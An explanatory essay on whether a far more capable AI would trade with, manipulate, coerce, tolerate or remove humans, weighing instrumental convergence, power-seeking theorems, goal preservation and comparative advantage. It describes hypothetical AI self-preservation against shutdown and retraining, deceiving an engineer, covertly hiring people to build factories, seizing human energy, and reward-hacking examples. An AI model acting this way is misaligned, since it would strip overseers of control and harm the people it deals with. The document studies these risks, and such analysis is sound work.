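# How an AI's capability advantage affects whether it manipulates, tolerates or disregards humans

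## What a capability advantage is, and the ways a stronger agent can treat a weaker one

An artificial intelligence (AI) that was much better than people at most things could trade with them, trick them, threaten them, leave them in peace, harm them by accident or get rid of them. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree about which of these to expect. Part of the disagreement is about how much follows from the AI's capability advantage alone. Here, a capability advantage means how far one agent exceeds another at achieving its goals across many kinds of task. An agent is anything that acts toward goals, such as a person, a company, an animal or an AI system.

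Humans have an enormous capability advantage over honeybees, jellyfish and plankton, but treat each differently. Beekeepers house bees, feed them and truck their hives to places that need pollinating. They also take the honey and replace it with cheap syrup, breed queens by artificial insemination and kill those that perform badly. People mostly avoid jellyfish. A swimmer who sees one changes direction, which is far easier than clearing the sea of jellyfish. Hardly anyone thinks about plankton, although what people do to the oceans affects them too.

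The size of the capability gap does little to explain these differences. Bees make something people want, jellyfish sting but are easy to avoid, and plankton neither help nor hinder most human plans in any way people notice. These cases show that knowing one party is far more capable than another is not enough to predict how the stronger party will behave. Whether they also show which outcome is most likely with AI is more contested.

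### Capability apart from power, speed and numbers

Capability is easily confused with power, which is what an agent can bring about from its current position, with the money, tools, legal authority and access it has. To isolate capability, imagine that two agents swap resources and positions. Any difference in results that follows the agents through the swap is a difference in capability. Henry VI had a king's position but very little capability when he inherited the English throne at nine months old. A brilliant hacker in a prison cell with no computer has capability but lacks the resources to use it.

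AI systems in 2026 are closer to the hacker than to the infant king. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company, which makes ChatGPT, had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents did a good deal of the work but had little authority. People at the company still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This arrangement may not last, since a capable agent can often use its capability to gain money or access.

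Speed is different from capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this is largely because they take fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. But speed doesn't help an agent with a task it cannot do at all, and someone who works slowly may still solve a problem that others can't. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which no one else had managed to do in three and a half centuries. The distinction is less clear when time is limited. In a live negotiation or a cyberattack, an agent that thinks ten times faster may be better because it can act before the other side has worked out a response.

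The number of copies matters too, since a company can run a great many copies of one AI model at once, but extra copies don't help equally with every task. METR treats solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could split the problems between them. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense to somebody who remembers what they have already tried. Ants outnumber people by more than a million to one, but no number of ants could do this. A large enough group can still overwhelm a cleverer opponent, however.

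An AI can be more capable than people and still have less power than they do. People who control its electricity, computers and off switch can stop it for as long as they keep that control, even if it outperforms them at every task on a test.

### Six ways to treat a weaker party

The everyday words for these treatments overlap, so they need fairly strict definitions.

- Trade is an exchange in which each side gives up something for something it values more, and either side can refuse and be no worse off than before the offer.
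- Manipulation is steering someone's choices by exploiting or bypassing their judgement, as opposed to giving them good reasons, paying them or forcing them.
- Coercion is getting one's way by force, or by a threat to leave the other party worse off than if one had made no demand.
- Toleration is knowingly leaving a weaker party alive and able to pursue its own ends when one could do otherwise.
- Disregard is acting without giving a weaker party's interests any weight, whether or not the action harms it.
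- Removal is getting rid of the weaker party on purpose, by killing it or by driving it out.

Trade differs from coercion in what happens to the weaker party if it refuses. A shopkeeper can turn down a bulk order and lose only the sale, but refusing a protection racket means losing the shop. The two can look alike from outside because in both cases the weaker party hands something over and the stronger party does what it promised.

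Disregard describes what the stronger agent considered in making a decision, while the other five treatments describe what it does, so disregard can accompany any of them. A swimmer who steers around a jellyfish only to avoid a sting tolerates the jellyfish but gives its interests no weight. Disregard is a treatment on its own when the weaker party plays no part in the stronger agent's plan, as plankton play no part in a swimmer's. Its opposite is regard, the weight an agent gives to a weaker party's interests for their own sake.

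Real relationships usually mix several kinds of treatment. A beekeeper protects the hive and takes the honey, which resembles trade except that the bees can't decline. The keeper also puffs smoke into the hive before opening it. The smoke bypasses any judgement the bees may have by triggering a response that evolved for fires, in which they fill up on honey instead of defending the nest.

### Cases on the border

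A stronger agent can keep a weaker one alive and care about it without tolerating it in the sense above. Zoo animals often live longer than they would in the wild, and the vets and keepers may have plenty of regard for them. But a tiger in an enclosure cannot hunt, roam or choose a mate, so the zoo is still coercing it. An AI that kept humanity safe and fed but permanently under its control would be treating humans in a similar way.

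A nature reserve is a much closer example of toleration. A government that could log a forest leaves it standing, and the animals inside get on with their lives. This counts as toleration even if the government's motive is tourism or clean drinking water, because the definition concerns what the animals can do. Motive still affects how long toleration is likely to last. A reserve that exists for tourists is at risk when they stop coming. Toleration also comes in degrees. Rangers cull deer, and a wolf may lose its protection when it crosses the boundary.

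Suppose a construction crew builds a road through an anthill. If nobody knew the ants were there, this is disregard with a lethal result. It is still disregard if a surveyor spotted the nest and the engineers carried on without a second thought, because knowing about an interest is different from giving it weight. If the crew poisons the nest because tunnels would weaken the roadbed, this is removal, since getting rid of the ants is now part of the plan. The engineers might also care a little about the ants but build through the nest anyway because a detour would cost a million dollars. In that case they have some regard for the ants, but too little to change the route. The ants die in every case, but different things could have saved them. Better information might have helped if nobody knew about the nest, and a cheaper detour might have helped if the engineers cared a little. Neither would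 have made a difference to engineers who gave the ants no weight.

Training a dog to sit for a biscuit can combine trade, manipulation and coercion. It resembles trade because the trainer gets obedience, the dog gets food, and a dog that stays standing loses only the biscuit. Trainers commonly reward every success at first and then only an occasional one, because a habit built this way fades more slowly. This is mildly manipulative, since it uses a quirk in how animals learn to keep the dog obeying after most of the rewards have stopped. A trainer who skips the dog's breakfast to make it want the biscuit more adds some coercion. One rough sign that influence is manipulative is that it would stop working if its target understood it. The sign isn't perfect, since advertisements work on people who know their purpose.

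### Misalignment, leverage and two kinds of decision

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. The term does not imply malice. If a company wants an assistant that helps its users, but training produces one that aims for high user ratings, the assistant is misaligned, even though helping users and pleasing them usually coincide.

Leverage is the weaker side's ability to withhold something from the stronger side or cause it a loss. Bees have some leverage of both kinds because they pollinate and can sting. But they cannot threaten to stop pollinating or promise to resume in return for better terms, so they get much less from their leverage than a trade union would.

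In a reactive decision, a cue triggers a fixed or learned response, and the agent doesn't compare consequences. In a deliberative decision, the agent models several options, works out what would follow from each and compares them. The swimmer who jerks away from something soft and translucent is reacting, while the town council that weighs a net against a warning sign, or against closing the beach, is deliberating. Most agents make both kinds of decision, and so do the parties they deal with. The trainer's trick works on the dog because the dog's sitting is largely reactive.

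### How far ahead AI is in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI capability relative to people is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can keep working.

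In March 2025 the leading model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest assessment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. It also finds that models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so AI already has the capability advantage in that kind of work.

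AI progress is less even on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks set by METR. Models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff reportedly found none of the designs useful. That finding is slightly at odds with METR's rating of the newest models on this work, which rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models probably lag on these tasks because developers train them by rewarding success, which is simple when a computer can check the answer and much harder when success is vague or takes months to show.

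An agent's abilities can be uneven even within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how well the company's agents did on real work inside the company. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs but, as Udinmwen notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), failed at 75% of the harder coding jobs on the software that runs finished models.

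The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like these as evidence that the famous charts mislead. He compared the horizons that benchmark scores would predict, at an 80% success rate, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google see in their own work. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He criticizes extrapolation from benchmarks rather than METR's measurements. METR (2026) acknowledged part of the reason for the gap in a January note, which pointed out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require collaboration. Trading with people, manipulating them and coercing them all involve dealing with people, so self-contained software tasks reveal little about how good an AI is at that.

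Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no proper scale. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but ten extra points on a benchmark might reflect a trivial improvement or a huge one. We can usually tell from scores which of two models is better, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, "ten times more capable than a human" has no definite meaning. Many claims about a growing advantage need only an ordering, however. For example, we can say that an AI will need people less as it gets better at their jobs without knowing what "twice as good" would mean.

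How a far more capable AI would treat people depends not only on the capability gap but also on its goals, how much it still needs humans, what they can make it lose, and whether manipulating them is easier than paying or forcing them. It also depends on whether the two sides want the same land, energy and materials, how much regard the AI has for weaker beings, and whether each side acts from habit or from planning. A growing advantage may push these factors in different directions. What the stronger side owes the weaker one is a further question that depends partly on moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake.

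## Why many different goals give an agent reasons to control or remove others

An AI that wanted to cure malaria and an AI that wanted to corner the copper market could both use money, computers and electricity, and neither would get far if somebody switched it off. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an intermediate (or instrumental) goal because it helps with something else. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies their book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to driving, where people have different destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel at some point.

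If the thesis is right, we can predict something about how a far more capable AI would treat people without knowing its ultimate goals, though philosophers disagree about how much we can predict.

### The argument from Omohundro and Bostrom

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine would have a reason to protect itself even if nobody programmed it to. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he started from microeconomics rather than from speculation about machine psychology. If a machine chooses whatever best serves its goal, as economists often assume of a firm, it has a reason to avoid being wrecked, because a wrecked machine makes no further progress toward almost any goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom built on this work but disliked the word because it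 suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people do it because failing to would get in the way of so much else.

Bostrom's version of the argument has roughly four steps.

1. An agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. Some things, such as staying in operation or having more resources, would raise the chance of achieving that goal. They would do so for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations.
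3. The agent reasons well enough about means and ends to notice this.
4. So agents with many different goals are likely to pursue those things.

The first step doesn't apply to every agent, since one that cared only about the next second would have little reason to try to survive beyond it. Bostrom combines the argument with his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is true (whether intelligence brings moral motivation with it is a separate dispute), we can't assume that a brilliant AI would want anything people would recognise as worthwhile.

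Bostrom names five things that many agents would want, with exceptions. One is survival, because an agent that still exists can keep working on its goal. But software can copy itself, so a program need not preserve every copy if another carries on. Another is keeping the same goal, because an agent whose goal changes will probably stop working toward the old one. But an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had done so, if nobody would deal with it otherwise. Better reasoning also helps with most goals, but it has costs. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

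The other two are better technology and more resources. An agent with the right technology can use matter and energy for almost any goal. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources after making them, to check repeatedly that it had made 32. It would do this only if checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the second step also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. An obvious account, that an action promotes a goal by making it more likely, may be too broad. Buying a lottery ticket makes a rich retirement more likely, but hardly anyone would consider it a way to plan for retirement.

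### Useful to have and worth pursuing

The move to Bostrom's last step combines the claim that power would be useful for most goals with the claim that capable agents will in fact pursue it, but the first can be true without the second. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and he might well fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction with a bank robbery. Money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

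These examples block the inference in different ways. Gallow would have to give up a lot and would probably fail, but a large enough capability advantage could change both. Thorstad would still have scruples about robbing a bank however good he was at it.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door lets the agent pick any of three. The agent stays permanently in the outcome it reaches. We don't know how much reward it gets from each outcome.

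Suppose the four rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, in some unknown order. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. The 10 is behind the left door in six of these and behind the right door in the other 18, so the right door is better for three quarters of the possible goals. The same holds if we draw the four rewards independently from one distribution and ignore ties, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best. For most of these goals, the agent goes right because the outcome it wants most is there, even if it doesn't value having options.

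If the left door stands for shutdown, most goals will favour staying on, because there is one way to be off and many ways to be on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the game's rules but replace its scoring with an arbitrary preference over what happens on the screen, most such preferences still favour not dying straight away, since death leads to a single frozen screen while survival leads to thousands of other possibilities.

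"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over a range of goals. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3. An agent that keeps its options open is therefore seeking power under this definition.

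The general theorem doesn't promise three quarters. It covers any set of rewards, and "most" means that at least as many reorderings of those rewards favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The agent behaves optimally. Real AI systems make mistakes, and Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to them but have not proved it.
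- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, with the outcomes relabelled.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over the long run, so it doesn't mind waiting.
- Every reordering of the rewards counts equally, although developers try to choose good goals rather than random ones.

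The theorem doesn't include anyone besides the agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else. To get from the theorem to the treatment of humans, we have to ask what humans can do for such an agent or to it.

### Humans as tools, obstacles and holders of resources

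Humans matter to the agent because they affect the things on Bostrom's list. They can do work that the agent can't yet do for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that builds up its own factories by hiring people for small, innocent-looking tasks, with none of them aware of the others. Humans are also obstacles, because they can switch the agent off, rewrite its goal or build a second powerful AI that would compete with it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in If Anyone Builds It that the threat of a rival might push an AI to act before it was ready, because it couldn't control when the rival appeared. Humans also live on land, use energy and consist of atoms, all of which the agent could put to some other use.

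One person can be a tool, an obstacle and a competitor for resources. An engineer at a power station keeps the AI's electricity on, could cut it off, and uses some of it to heat her house. The AI might pay her to keep the station running, deceive her so that she never considers cutting it off, or replace her with a robot and take the electricity she was using. An agent has reason to keep a tool at least until a better one is available, and comparative advantage matters to the choice between keeping and replacing it. An agent can hide from an obstacle, win it over, disarm it or destroy it, and it can buy resources, seize them or look for them elsewhere.

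None of this requires malice, in the sense of a final goal of hurting people. The engineer's AI would have the same reasons for dealing with her if it wanted to prove theorems instead of grow wheat. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives an example in which neither side is hostile. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could both be happy with red cubes, but they will probably come into conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

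Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent of this kind will keep behaving well. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which cooperates with people because that gets it the most digits. It would destroy them as soon as it expected that to yield more digits. But the same reasoning can favour leaving people alone if they are easier to avoid than to remove, as jellyfish are.

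### How capability changes the calculation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the best-known version of the argument that AI might seek power over humanity. In Thorstad's summary, Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He argues that some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and that the problem will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered. He counts this outcome as an existential catastrophe (a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects).

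On Carlsmith's account, an AI's incentive to seek power depends on how much it would gain by taking power, how likely it is to succeed, and how well it would do if it didn't try. Suppose an AI values full control at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and continued cooperation with people at 60. An attempt has an expected value of 5 if the chance of success is 5%, and 90 if the chance is 90%, so the AI does better by trying only when the chance is above 60%.

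A growing capability advantage makes an AI more likely to succeed if it tries to take control, and gives it more ways to try. For example, an AI that can break into another company's computers could hide a copy of itself there. But a larger advantage may also make cooperation more valuable, because a very capable AI could get much of what it wanted through honest work. If cooperation were worth 95% as much as successfully taking control, and failure were worth nothing, the AI would need better than a 95% chance of success to justify trying. Some goals also give an AI very little to gain from control. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, which hoarding resources would only delay.

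An agent's technology also affects which resources are worth taking. Bostrom expects that an AI able to build self-replicating space probes could settle much of the reachable universe after one successful launch, so it might expand even if the extra resources were of little use to it. An agent without such technology often wouldn't find expansion worth the effort, and one with equally capable rivals might find that those rivals had already taken everything.

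Gallow doubts that costs fall as intelligence rises. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says a superintelligence would face low costs is assuming something about its desires. This is a good point about an AI that hates to interrupt its calculations. It is less convincing about the odds of success, which don't depend on what the AI wants, or about the time and electricity an attempt uses, since a more capable agent could need less of both.

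Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but concludes that the claim may not predict much. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, a billion dollars and a seat in the cabinet are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on the person's goals. Tarsney finds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Their options are easier to compare, since an agent in control of everything would have both the money and the cabinet.

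### Gallow on random desires

Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. Given any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. But with three or more, some can be more likely than others to be her favourite, and Gallow finds three biases.

Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance. An action's value is an average over its possible outcomes, and an average of many random numbers tends to land near the middle. A more predictable action's value depends on fewer outcomes, so it is more often very high or very low, and therefore more often the highest of the available options. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three actions have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

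The agent also tends, in many decisions, to keep her current desires, and she tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, and she can either take the one offered today or wait and choose from the other four tomorrow. There is a four in five chance that the prize she wants most is one of the later ones, so, as with the right-hand door, she will probably wait.

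But an agent can gain more choices by risking its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. She is likely to play, because many more of her possible plans start that way. He also doubts that getting rid of humanity would leave her with more choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for her to make. And even where she is biased towards an option, she may be unlikely to choose it, just as someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but is very unlikely to say either.

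Gallow and Turner's group reach different conclusions partly because Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about, whereas the agent at the doors cares only about where it ends up. Sia might, for example, prefer not to interrupt its calculation of pi to turn humanity's atoms into something else.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a reply that doesn't rely on random desires. It derives the incentive from the fact that shutdown makes an agent less likely to achieve any goal that needs it to keep running, which is true however common such goals are. But the paper also concedes Gallow's main point, that knowing the direction of an incentive without knowing its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

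Another reply is that nobody will choose an AI's desires at random. Gallow agrees, and assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. Training could make an AI safer than Sia, because developers reward helpfulness. It could also make an AI more dangerous, because developers reward persistence on long projects, which an AI can finish only if it keeps running and has resources. Gallow's results are a serious problem for the view that catastrophe follows from intelligence and a random goal, but they are much less informative about the goals that training will actually produce.

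### Would an agent protect its goals?

An AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to resist developers who try to retrain it. But *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to do what the goal requires. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so giving it up isn't irrational in this way.

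In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the desire and never finish. Southan and his co-authors would say that she does nothing irrational by leaving the button alone, since by the second day she doesn't want a blue wall. The critic thinks she goes wrong when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue then and is choosing something that will prevent it.

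The disagreement is about how an agent evaluates the future. An agent that maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ), where V₀ is what it values now and sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, judges every future state by its present values, so it has a reason to protect them. One that maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is what it will value at time t, judges each state by the values it will have then. It would have no reason to protect its values, and if it could, it would immediately rewrite itself to want something very easy to get. Southan denies that his argument relies on this second kind of agent, since he claims only that giving up a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied. He also describes the paper's target as narrow, and accepts as plausible that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons, such as judging the future by its present values.

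The critic seems right about any agent that cares about the wall itself. Someone who wants the wall to be blue tomorrow has a reason not to lose interest tonight, because that would make a blue wall less likely. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to an AI that maximises paperclips and considers protecting ecosystems instead. The AI still judges the switch by how many paperclips would result. It might switch if a more powerful AI kidnapped it and ordered it to.

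If Southan and his colleagues are right, though, an AI would have one less reason to see its developers as an obstacle. It might accept retraining but still object to being switched off.

### How much power an agent would want

Most people want some power, in the sense that they want to be paid for their work. Far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad argues that this is partly because most people would find world domination rather unappealing, not only because they expect to fail. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires that many capable agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded, which is a much stronger claim than that they will seek some power.

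Having several goals makes this stronger claim harder to defend. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals overall. Staying switched on might help an AI finish its research but stop it from achieving its goal of obeying its operators. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

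Thorstad also objects to using Turner's theorem as evidence for catastrophe. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why an AI that was taking over would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to take over. An AI that wanted to save whales would also seek power in the theorem's sense, because it would want to be in a good position to save them.

His second objection is that results based on counting outcomes are too easy to change. Suppose developers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. In the door example, splitting the left-hand outcome into ten means that ten out of thirteen random goals favour going left. Either we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, in which case the number of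 states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

The third objection concerns reordering the values an agent assigns to different actions. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get someone who enjoys robbing old ladies. This doesn't mean that the first person nearly became a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the things she could have done doesn't mean she came any closer to becoming one.

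A defender could answer the Dreamland objection by saying that an active AI's options differ in ways that matter to many goals, while the states in Dreamland barely differ. That reply is reasonable, but it requires assumptions about what the AI cares about, which Thorstad thinks the argument has been missing.

Defenders can also point out that training sometimes goes wrong. Developers rewarded one simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand morality far better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows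 that the model knew what people would want, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI would do with a real chance of getting its way, because an AI could know what people want without wanting it too.

Carlsmith's argument may also need less than Thorstad says, because its premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power, not that a wide range of intelligent agents will. If companies deploy thousands of different systems, a few dangerous ones could cause a catastrophe if they are capable enough and the others don't stop them. Thorstad's objections therefore weaken the claim that catastrophe is the normal result of building capable AI more than they weaken the claim that it is a serious risk.

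### Does a flexible intelligence have one overriding goal?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea that a single goal determines everything an agent does. Evolution gave animals many separate, often conflicting preferences that keep one another in check. A hungry dieter, for example, eats without restraint and remembers the diet once the hunger has passed. Heylighen thinks language models have absorbed a similar mix of preferences from human writing. He argues that a model planning a paperclip factory wouldn't suggest using human flesh, because nothing in the text it learned from makes that a plausible next step.

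He also argues that a strict maximiser couldn't work. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which gives about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far more complicated. An AI trying to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and work out how its precautions against each affected all the others.

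But chess programs beat the best human players without checking every possible game. Heylighen accepts that such shortcuts exist but replies that they tend to work only for particular kinds of problem. Yet money and energy are useful shortcuts for a great many problems. People save for emergencies because they can't list everything that might go wrong, and an AI that couldn't foresee its obstacles would have a similar reason to build up reserves.

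Instrumental convergence can also apply to an AI with many goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with between a hundred and ten million strange preferences, and pursuing any of them could put it in competition with humans for the same energy. Having more preferences makes it more likely that at least one counts against harming people, but that one may not outweigh the rest.

Grace agrees with Heylighen that perfect maximisers can't exist, but she isn't entirely reassured. She describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also opens the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Humans may not be very far along this spectrum, yet they are already close enough to maximisers to be alarming. Near the thermostat end, she imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules. It could tidy a house reliably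 without ever looking for new ways to make it tidier.

Grace thinks companies may prefer this more limited kind of AI, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers tend to cause trouble for their users, demand for them will be lower. But some of the harm will fall on people who had no say in the purchase, so she expects companies to build systems that pursue goals more single-mindedly than would be best for society.

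## When the stronger agent still needs the weaker one

Some people hope that AI's dependence on human workers, such as power station engineers, will keep human-AI relations good for both sides, however capable AI becomes. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, finds versions of this hope among economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, has written that when AI complements people's work, people stay indispensable and so keep their bargaining power.

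The most ambitious version of the argument is that people would still have something to sell to an AI that was better than them at everything. It relies on the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

An agent has an absolute advantage in making a good if it uses fewer resources than the other agent would. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make that good. Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the difference with a human and an AI who both want hamburgers and cat videos and need energy to make them.

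| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI has a huge absolute advantage in making both hamburgers and videos. But it could make four hamburgers with the energy it spends on one video, while the human gives up only one hamburger to make a video. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in videos.

Suppose the human makes a video and swaps it with the AI for two hamburgers. He uses 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers that would have taken him 20,000 to make. The AI uses 10 joules to get a video that would have taken it 20. Both are better off at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video. This would still be true if the AI became a thousand times more efficient at making both goods, because a video would still take it as much energy as four hamburgers.

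The economics writer Noah Smith applies this to jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He thinks people might keep good jobs however capable AI gets, provided something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of computer chips could do this, as could restrictions on the land and energy data centres use. The available AI would then be used for its most valuable work, leaving other work for people.

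Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the jobs would be good. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the theory implies some human labour will stay valuable but doesn't predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains. In the example, the AI would never pay more than four hamburgers for a video, since it could make the video itself with the 20 joules it takes to make four hamburgers.

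*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds a similar ceiling for a whole economy. Once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and workers' share of national income approaches zero. Restrepo still expects some people to work, because computing power would go first to the work that growth depends on. In Fortune's (2026) summary of his argument, most jobs aren't important enough to bother replacing.

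The human in the example gains from trade partly because he already owns the energy he uses. If he had to buy 10,000 joules from the AI, the AI would give up enough energy to make 500 videos, and he could offer only one in return.

### What stops the AI from taking everything

Ricardo's argument assumes that neither side can seize what the other owns. Armstrong's example shows what can happen if the AI is able to.

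Suppose the human can make 100 videos a day, using a million joules. Trading for all of them at two hamburgers each saves the AI 1,000 joules a day. Taking the human's energy would give it a million joules a day, enough for 50,000 videos. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, it would do better by trying whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. Armstrong puts the threshold at one in fifty thousand, but his figures don't support that. If the AI became ten times more efficient at making both goods, trade would save it only 100 joules a day and the threshold would fall to one in ten thousand.

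The AI prefers trading with the human to leaving him alone, but it prefers robbing him to either. Armstrong concludes that trade gives people no extra security. They would first need some other protection, such as an AI that didn't want to rob them or one that expected to lose more than it gained by robbing them. Comparative advantage would then give the AI a reason to trade with them.

Countries often trade with weaker neighbours they could probably conquer, and they have good reasons to. Armstrong notes that much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. Wars also damage the winner, and a government that wanted to invade a friendly country would have trouble persuading its own public. These reasons would apply much less to an AI that wanted a country's energy and had no use for its people.

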